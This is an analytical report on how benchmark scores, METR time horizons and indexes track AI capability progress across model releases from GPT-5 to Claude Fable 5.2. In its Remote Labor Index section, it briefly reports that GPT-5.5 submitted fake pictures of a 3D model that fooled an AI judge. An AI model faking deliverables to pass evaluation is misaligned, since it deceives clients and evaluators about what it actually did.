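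The index also relies on the assumption that one number can sum up a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Still, the index predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of the time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

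### Why a few points can double the time horizon

A steady rise in the ECI goes with a time horizon that keeps doubling. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling. Lewis found a similar pattern within METR's own test. When he compared the horizons with the plain percentage of tasks that each model completed, every six percentage points corresponded to about one doubling. In other words, the horizon is close to an exponential function of the raw score:

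$$h \approx h_0 \times 2^{(s - s_0)/6}$$

Here *s* is a model's score in percentage points, and *h*₀ is the horizon of a model that scores *s*₀. A gain of 12 points quadruples the horizon, and a gain of 18 points multiplies it by eight.

A small score gain can reflect a large capability gain because of how task lengths are spread out. METR's original tasks ran from about a second to 16 hours, a range of nearly 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across that range, each doubling would contain about 6.3% of them. A model that completed every task up to its horizon and none beyond it would then gain about six points each time its horizon doubled. Real models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, but these roughly cancel out.

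The forum post *How to game the METR plot* estimated each model's horizon from its overall accuracy alone and found the same exponential trend as when the results for individual tasks are used. Its author suspected that the logistic curve produced the trend almost automatically, but a METR employee replied that other curves produce it too. On this account, the trend arises because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores have been rising at a roughly steady rate.

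The six-point rule works fairly well on individual releases. According to another reply to the post, o3 completed 66% of the tasks, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The rule predicts a horizon for GPT-5 that is 1.6 times o3's, and one for Opus 4.5 that is 1.8 times GPT-5's. The ratios between METR's published horizons are about 1.5 and 2.1.

So when one headline reports a rise of five or six points and another reports a doubled horizon, both may describe the same improvement on different scales. The doubling isn't extra evidence of a leap not reflected in the score, but it can still be important even though the score gain is modest.

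The rule is too rough to use for small differences, partly because METR had few tasks at some lengths. Only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, so if a model completed a few more of them, its estimate could change a lot. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### Was Opus 4.6 a bigger advance than everything before it?

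Lewis uses Opus 4.6 to show why the time horizon should not be treated as a direct measure of capability. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, this point release would have been a greater advance than all previous AI progress combined.

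The same release looks like a solid but ordinary step on the Epoch index. Epoch AI puts Opus 4.5 at 150.0 and Opus 4.6 at 155.0, and that five-point gain is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. By the six-point rule, the rise in horizon corresponds to completing about eight more tasks in every 100.

Lewis admits that the example may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and its estimate was very uncertain. Measured by the 80% horizon, its advance was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But whenever a horizon more than doubles, the gain in minutes is larger than all the progress before it. This was also true of Opus 4.5's gain over Opus 4.1.

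Lewis also gives the best reply to his own argument. Human working time is a meaningful unit because it has a true zero, and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. METR timed people on the tasks without assuming anything about how fast models would improve. The match between rising scores and exponentially longer tasks is therefore a finding, and could have turned out differently if models had struggled with short and long tasks alike. Exponential growth often sounds absurd when put this way, but a bank balance that doubles every decade also gains more in the latest decade than in all the earlier ones together.

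He answers that the exponential may come from people, because the time someone needs seems to rise sharply as a task gets harder for them. A child might take a minute over a multiplication that an adult does in a second, but the adult isn't 60 times better at maths. The gap between METR's contractors and its staff on the same repairs supports this, since most people would attribute it to the staff knowing the code. If a fixed increase in ability divides the time needed by a fixed factor, the logarithm of the horizon is the better measure of ability, and progress looks like a straight line again.

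No experiment can show which of these is the real scale of capability. There is good reason to think in hours when deciding which jobs to hand over to an agent, but less when judging how much more skilled a new model is. In reply to *How to game the METR plot*, one of the people who built METR's test guessed that even for handing over work, a doubled horizon might speed up much longer tasks by only about 1.2 times.

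### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Claims that AI is speeding up or "hitting a wall" depend on comparing the size of recent gains with the size of earlier ones. The post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticized plotting benchmark scores over time to look for speed-ups and turning points. Epoch's analyses are more careful because they use scales designed to cover a wide range of ability.

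Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it dates to October 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, between those two dates, in September 2024.

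Fitting two straight lines to noisy data can produce a bend where none exists. When Ho and colleagues tested their own method on made-up data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), used a stricter test that fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the models that came next. It also repeated the analysis in ways that kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

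Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. For these, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's restrictions, such as no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, are unlike the conditions in which companies have been training their models. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes acceleration hard to detect.

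Lewis offers another explanation. Researchers released many new benchmarks at about the time reasoning models appeared, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models are strongest. As the mix of tests changed, the "general capability" that the index measures may have shifted toward the new models' strengths. The models would then seem to have improved faster in general, even if they had pulled ahead only in those subjects.

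Lewis did find that the benchmarks released from 2024 onward had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as the earlier ones. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, has a relatively shallow slope.

Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks in METR's test are brief software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Progress sped up at about the point where models had mastered the brief actions and started to improve on the projects. Compounding could explain this, because a small gain in accuracy at each step can raise success far more on long tasks than on short ones. Steady improvement at single steps would therefore look like an acceleration once the longer tasks began to determine the score. The acceleration would be misleading as a measure of single-step accuracy, but a user who needs the longer projects done would see faster improvement.

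A single curve also fits the two groups of tasks poorly. When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". Newer benchmarks might have steeper slopes for reasons that the formula handles correctly, in which case the acceleration would be real. Older benchmarks might only appear to have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them score near the top. Recalculating the index with only older or only newer benchmarks might help separate these explanations, but he didn't try it, because splitting already sparse data could hide a real change. Epoch also has doubts about how far the result extends, because the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming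 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to do better.

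## Which releases looked small but changed what agents could do?

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out between August 2025 and November 2026. Each looked like a modest update by at least one common measure, but other evidence suggests that each let agents do noticeably more. That evidence varies in quality. Some of it comes from the companies that released the models, and lower prices, new software around the model or users' free time at Christmas could explain some of what users noticed.

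### GPT-5: steady progress under a big name

Many people expected GPT-5 to be a leap when OpenAI released it in August 2025. It scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1% for o3, and its time horizon was two hours and 17 minutes against o3's one hour and 32 minutes.

The newsletter post *GPT-5*, subtitled "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people", compares the release with earlier ones. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been far more useful than the model before, and o1 and o3 had surprised people by reasoning before they answered. Most other updates had been incremental. GPT-5 seemed a larger change to people with the free version of ChatGPT, who were mostly moving up from the older GPT-4o, than to subscribers who already had o3.

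Soon after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reviewed the year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt recalled some reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, and had trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. Greenblatt still saw no very large jumps, and concluded that progress on agentic programming was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

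According to figures in Greenblatt's post, METR's horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. The post adds that a single jump at o3, followed by a return to the older pace, would also fit the data. GPT-5 supports that reading. METR added o3 to its charts on April 16, 2025 and GPT-5 112 days later, on August 6. A horizon that grows by a factor of 1.5 in 112 days doubles about every 195 days, close to the long-run pace.

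A reader of the post offered another explanation, that OpenAI may have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, put pressure on their prices and avoid alarming the public, while developing better models in private. In that case GPT-5 would be poor evidence of what the company could build. In a reply under the post at Redwood Research, Greenblatt said that the new estimates rested mostly on the whole year's progress, and that GPT-5 had only prompted the write-up. Some people took GPT-5's muted reception to mean that AI progress had stalled. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*.

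### How frequent releases shrink each step

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 29 months before GPT-5. With a doubling time of 210 days, the time horizon would have grown about 18-fold over that period. Few people experienced this growth as one leap, because o1, o3 and many smaller updates came out in between. If OpenAI had not released those models, GPT-5 would have introduced the public to reasoning models and a far longer time horizon on the same day.

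If the horizon doubles every *D* days and a company releases a model every *g* days, each release multiplies the horizon by

$$2^{g/D}$$

The table uses a doubling time of 210 days and the rough rule that each doubling corresponds to a gain of six percentage points on METR's tasks.

| Time between releases | Horizon multiplies by | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 3.4 |
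| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 |
| 29 months | 18 | 25 |

Progress is equally fast in every row. GPT-5's gain over o3 matches the second row, and its gain over GPT-4 would fall in the last row. A company that released a model every month would add less than one point each time, which is smaller than the 1.2-point standard error in the earlier example of two models taking the same 500-problem test. Each new version could be indistinguishable from the previous one on that test, even though a year of these releases would more than triple the horizon.

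Competitors' releases make the steps between models smaller still. Between o3 and GPT-5, METR also added results for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, so anyone following the whole field could compare GPT-5 with an intermediate model.

### Claude Opus 4.5: a turning point with several possible causes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) reports that it scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5. The difference is 18 or 19 of the 500 problems, or about one in six of those Sonnet 4.5 failed. Opus 4.5 was the first model to score above 80%, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes it as only slightly ahead of the best models from Google and OpenAI.

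Independent tests gave mixed results. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 70 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks, level with GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro's 73. Opus 4.5 led with 44% on Terminal-Bench Hard, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. METR estimated its time horizon at 293 minutes, more than double GPT-5's, though with a wide margin of error.

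Many programmers remember the release of Opus 4.5 as a turning point. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on software writer Martin Fowler's website, quotes two of them. Adam Tornhill stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, and now directs agents that write it. Simon Willison described models getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many harder coding problems. The note credits GPT-5.2 as well as Opus 4.5 for the change.

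Anthropic's evidence suggests how a modest score gain could matter so much. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, one customer reports 50% to 75% fewer errors in calling tools and building code. By the compounding formula, a reduction of that size would let an agent finish tasks two to four times as long, provided these are the errors that make it fail. Anthropic's testers also said that some tasks that had been almost impossible for Sonnet 4.5 were now within reach. But the company chose which comments to publish, so they may not be typical.

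The launch post also describes a case where a benchmark counted a success as a failure. In a simulated airline service desk, a customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's rules didn't allow. Opus 4.5 found that the rules did allow a cabin upgrade, after which the airline could change the flights. This solution was legitimate, but the model lost the mark because the benchmark's designers had expected a refusal.

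#### Did the model cause the change?

In *Claude Code Hits Different*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, shared the excitement about Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after six to nine months of using such agents extensively. But the improvement seemed to come at least weeks after Anthropic had added the model to the product. Lambert suspected that a small product change had produced a massive gain, whether real or perceived.

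If the model alone had caused the change, someone who already used Claude Code every day should have noticed within days. A later change to the harness would explain the delay. The time users need to discover that an agent can now do a task it used to fail would also explain it, since people don't retry such tasks every week.

Cost probably mattered too. Anthropic cut the price of Opus from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) It also removed Opus-specific caps and raised overall limits, so subscribers on its more expensive plans could use about as much Opus as they had previously used Sonnet. One of Anthropic's customers said earlier Opus models had been the best available but too expensive. Many developers may therefore have experienced a change in late 2025 because they could now use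 Anthropic's best model all day.

Opus also matched Sonnet 4.5's best SWE-bench Verified score with 76% fewer output tokens when set to medium effort, which limits how much the model writes while working. Work that took a million output tokens with Sonnet cost $15 for that output, and would have cost about $6 with Opus. The headline score didn't reflect this saving, which users could choose instead of a higher score.

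These savings began on the day of release, so they can't explain the delay unless people were slow to change their habits. The Christmas break fits the timing better. *November Inflection* suggests that it gave people who had been too busy with their jobs a couple of weeks to try the new models. Lambert was already a heavy user, so extra free time doesn't explain Lambert's experience. But the break may also have led people to build hobby projects from scratch, and Lambert found the models much easier to use on new projects than on the large existing programs that companies maintain.

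No published experiment separates these causes. The clearest test would be to have experienced developers do the same tasks with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, using one fixed version of Claude Code and equal budgets. Records of how long people let Claude Code work before interrupting it could also help, though the model and its software both changed during the same period.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a flat score and a much longer horizon

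Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and at the same price, so this time a price cut can't explain the changes users noticed. Its score on SWE-bench Verified fell slightly, but other results rose.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 80.9% | 80.8% | almost none |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working through typed commands) | 59.8% | 65.4% | 14% fewer |
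| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 66.3% | 72.7% | 19% fewer |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 37.6% | 68.8% | 50% fewer |

Opus 4.6 also gained 190 Elo points over Opus 4.5 on GDPval-AA, in which a judge compares professional work from 44 occupations. Under Elo, a rating system from chess, a 190-point lead means the judge should prefer Opus 4.6's work about three times in four.

The release looked small only if you relied on SWE-bench Verified, where broken problems and memorized answers had already made high scores hard to interpret. A drop of a tenth of a percentage point on that benchmark equals half a problem, which is well within chance variation.

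METR's corrected estimate of the horizon of Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, which is almost two and a half times the 293 minutes of Opus 4.5. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours, but lowered the figure on March 3 when it corrected a mistake in its regularization, an adjustment that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values.

The uncertainty is much larger than the correction. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than three and a half doublings, while the estimated gain over Opus 4.5 is only 1.3 doublings. Suppose the horizon had simply kept doubling every 135 days, as in 2025. Two and a half months would have taken it from 293 minutes to about seven hours, which is well inside the interval. The data therefore can't distinguish an exceptional release from one that was on trend. (How to interpret a doubled horizon as a capability gain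 is a separate problem of scale.)

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its set contained 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. These counts are more convincing than the 12-hour figure because they don't depend on a fitted curve, although many of the task lengths were estimates rather than measured times. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

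#### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the best model's time horizon at the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, and the 2019 to 2025 trend of a little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Recent progress might have been faster, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

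By March 5, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was one doubling short of 24 hours, with ten months of the year left. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that their true horizon on METR's kind of software tasks would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

Besides METR's estimate, the revision drew on large projects carried out by agents. They had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and had converted a large game to run on a different system. A person working alone would need weeks or months for such projects. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people had expected. The projects had unusually exact specifications, which help an agent check its own work, so Cotra treated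 them as a separate category where the horizon might already exceed 100 hours.

Cotra also questioned whether very long tasks are difficult in the same way as shorter ones. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but they can divide a month-long project into a design document and separate pieces of work. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Still, on this account a moderate gain in ability could let agents complete projects that would take people far longer.

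The forecast shows how much one release changed an informed observer's expectations, but it isn't independent evidence of a leap, because Cotra works at METR and relied partly on the same noisy estimate.

#### What users saw, and what else changed

Some users date their turning point to Opus 4.6 rather than Opus 4.5. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, names Claude Code with Opus 4.6 as the first of three releases in a year that made him say "whoa". Afterward, he built an agent that works while he sleeps. This variation among users fits the idea that each kind of work has its own break-even point. Anthropic also surveyed its staff about the model as part of its safety assessment.

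Anthropic also released new software with Opus 4.6. It was the first Opus model that could take in a million tokens at once, and Anthropic added automatic summaries of older text so that an agent could keep working as it approached that limit. Claude Code gained teams of agents that work in parallel. These additions could explain part of what users noticed, but they explain less of the results on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are short. METR chooses a harness to suit each model, so its estimate may partly reflect how well the harness fits the model.

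### Claude Fable 5.2: a striking score with no "before"

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Gangwar (2026) covered the release under the headline *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, though the version number suggests a minor update. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model for everyday work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

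#### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about $600 per project.

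Freelancers supplied the projects. Each project includes a client's brief, the files needed and a finished version by a paid professional. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours. The finished work spans 72 file types.

The agent receives the brief and the files and must do the whole job. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. There is no partial credit, so an animation with one glaring fault may fail even if everything else is excellent. A moderate improvement in an agent's work could turn many narrow failures into passes.

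Human judges are expensive, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI judges couldn't replace them. The researchers had adjusted an AI judge to match human scores for older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that people did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. An AI judge that can't use 3D software well enough to do such a project may also be unable to check it.

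The index covers a much broader range of work than METR's tasks or SWE-bench, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on it to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

#### How much of the rise came with Fable 5.2?

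The best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%, when the index appeared in October 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports later scores of 4.17% for Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Fable 5 in July 2026. Opus 4.6 completed only ten projects despite its 12-hour horizon on software tasks, so its progress in software didn't carry over to most freelance work.

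Fable 5.1 has no published score on the index to compare with Fable 5.2's 41.3%, so it is unclear how much of the rise since Fable 5 came from the update from 5.1 to 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 lists dozens of capability tests, including several of professional work, but not this one. A score of 20% would mean that the update roughly doubled the number of acceptable projects, while a score of 35% would mean that three-quarters of the rise came before it.

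Fable 5.1 probably accounts for some of the gain on the index. Anthropic reported that its largest gains over Fable 5 included computer use, long agentic tasks and professional knowledge work, all of which the index requires. The comparison with Opus 5.5 can't show how much Fable 5.1 contributed, because Opus 5.5 belongs to a cheaper line of models. Fable 5.2 completed many projects that Opus 5.5 didn't, but Fable 5.1 might have completed some of them too. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doesn't address this possibility when it claims that the gain on the index alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can handle previously impossible tasks.

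Changes in testing conditions can also raise the score. The July tests introduced a harness in which a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Agents had up to 24 hours and a powerful graphics chip. Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. The rise from 4.17% to 16.1% therefore reflects a better model, a better harness and probably more computing.

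The July figure also covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. The missing projects were spread evenly across subjects and difficulty levels. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8. The missing projects therefore explain little of the gap between 16.1% and 41.3%, but differences in harness or budget might explain more.

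#### Fable 5.2 on other tests

Mowshowitz found that Fable 5.2 scored only slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on some ordinary benchmarks and much higher on others, while Opus 5.5 remained slightly ahead on two tests in which a judge assesses finished work. He expected no noticeable difference for most everyday uses and recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, which is also what Anthropic marketed it for.

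Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Fable 5.1 at 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-6 Astra at 166. Fable 5.2 later joined GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index, which suggests a gain of at least two points. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also ranks Fable 5.2 first on the company's own index, with a score of 65. At the max setting, the model took an average of 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task.

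A higher effort setting doesn't always produce a better score. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, at the second-highest effort setting, at a cost of $14.19 per task. At the highest setting, it scored 45.7% and cost $44.70 per task. This 3.4-point difference, from changing one setting on one model, is nearly as large as the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. An update could therefore appear to improve or regress because the developer chose a different setting for the headline score.

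Epoch AI also tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which followed the November releases, Hong (2026) tested six models, including both of the new ones, and none met the standard for an employee. This is consistent with the freelance result, because an agent can satisfy many one-off clients and still fall short of what an employer expects every week. But it is a reason not to treat 41.3% as the share of remote work in general that the model could do.

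### How strong is each case?

| Release | Headline score | Independent evidence | Strength as a hidden advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified up 5.8 points | Horizon up 1.5 times, close to the long-run trend | Weak |
| Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified up 3.7 points | Horizon more than double GPT-5's; second place on a general index | Moderate |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified down 0.1 points | Horizon up about 2.5 times, with a very wide interval | Fairly strong, but of uncertain size |
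| Fable 5.2 | Mixed | Top of two general indexes, but below Epoch's employee standard | Incomplete |

Opus 4.6 is the best example because it improved on several different tests while the best-known coding score and the price stayed the same. Evidence other than METR's estimate indicates that it was better than Opus 4.5, but the evidence that it was two and a half times better at anything depends on that estimate.

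For Opus 4.5, the evidence that people changed how they worked is stronger than the evidence that the model changed suddenly. Experienced programmers described new habits that lasted for months, which holiday enthusiasm alone probably wouldn't explain. A better model, a lower price and improvements to Claude Code could each have contributed, but nobody has measured how much each one did.

GPT-5 made an ordinary amount of progress but disappointed people because its name led them to expect more and earlier releases had already delivered most of the gain. Fable 5.2 may be the largest advance of the four. Running Fable 5.1 on the same 240 projects, with the same harness, budget and judges, would show how much of that advance came with the point release.

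## When have large score gains changed little in practice?

Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a large open-source project accepts, may reject code that passes every test. SWE-bench Verified checks only the tests, so its scores leave out much of what maintainers care about, such as whether other people can read the code and build on it.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two standards. Four active maintainers reviewed repairs to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. These three of the benchmark's 12 projects supply 95 of its 500 problems. The repairs came from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between June 2024 and September 2025.

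The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell them where each change came from. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. A good contribution normally includes new tests, but METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, so they were more lenient than usual.

Maintainers' decisions about which changes to accept are partly a matter of taste, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

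On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems. Maintainers accepted their work on about 21%, or 31% after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

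METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which has a standard error of about seven points because it is based on only 47 changes. Even if the true figure were as low as 55%, the gap would still be about 18 points.

The agents had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor would usually read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code.

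An acceptance rate can also hide progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet maintainers accepted barely more of Opus 4's work. But Opus 4's failures were less serious, because many repairs that would previously have failed the tests now worked, and maintainers objected only to the quality of the code. A developer can usually tidy up a working repair faster than fix a broken one. The step from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

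METR also used both standards to estimate time horizons.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the time horizon grew about tenfold when measured by the tests, but did not grow when measured by the maintainers' decisions. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. The horizon estimates are rough because the benchmark gives task lengths only as broad ranges and contains few long tasks. METR is confident in the large gap between the two measures, but not in the trend within either one.

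### Did acceptance rates stop rising?

METR estimated that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but called the evidence weak. When it included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The Entropic Thoughts post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and concluded from the same data that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the five acceptance rates: a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line. It left out each model in turn, fitted each description to the other four, and measured the error in predicting the missing rate. The flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the steady rise.

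These errors correspond to typical misses of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10 percentage points. The flat line's typical miss is less than 1.5 points smaller than the steady rise's, based on five models.

The release dates also favor the flat line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model, while the other four came out within about seven months of one another. Predicting its result with a sloping line means extending the line well beyond those four closely spaced points, so small errors in them can cause a large error in the prediction. Each model attempted only 95 problems, which alone gives its adjusted acceptance rate a standard error of about six points. Under these conditions, a flat line would on average predict better than a sloping one unless the true acceptance rate had risen by more than about 15 points in the 15 months. The result is therefore compatible with either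 no progress or substantial progress.

The data also end with Sonnet 4.5, released two months before Opus 4.5, which many programmers remember as a turning point. The author acknowledges this in a postscript but notes that people had also claimed big improvements throughout 2025. Those earlier claims are a fair reason to distrust excitement about new releases, but five acceptance rates can't show that progress had stopped.

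Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests newer models against a similar standard in its FrontierCode benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 projects wrote tasks and set out what they would require before accepting a solution. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The tasks and grading differ from METR's, so we can't tell from these scores how much acceptance has risen since Sonnet 4.5. Running old and new models on the same tasks, with the same maintainers, would measure the change.

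### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: working code that nobody could use yet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was less useful in practice than its scores suggested. It had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. METR (2025) then gave it 18 real tasks that had taken developers 1.3 hours on average, drawn from two large open-source projects those developers worked on. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, about the rate expected from its time horizon.

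METR's staff examined 15 of the model's attempts closely. None was ready to use, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or similar rules. One didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

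For all 15 attempts, the estimate was 42 minutes, compared with the 78 minutes or so a developer would need to do such a task from scratch. Even the failed attempts therefore look useful, although the reviewers had a finished human solution to compare with. Their estimates also leave out the time a developer would spend instructing the agent, waiting for it and finding out what was wrong.

### Did AI make experienced developers faster?

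*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial from the same period, measured the whole job, including that extra time. Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

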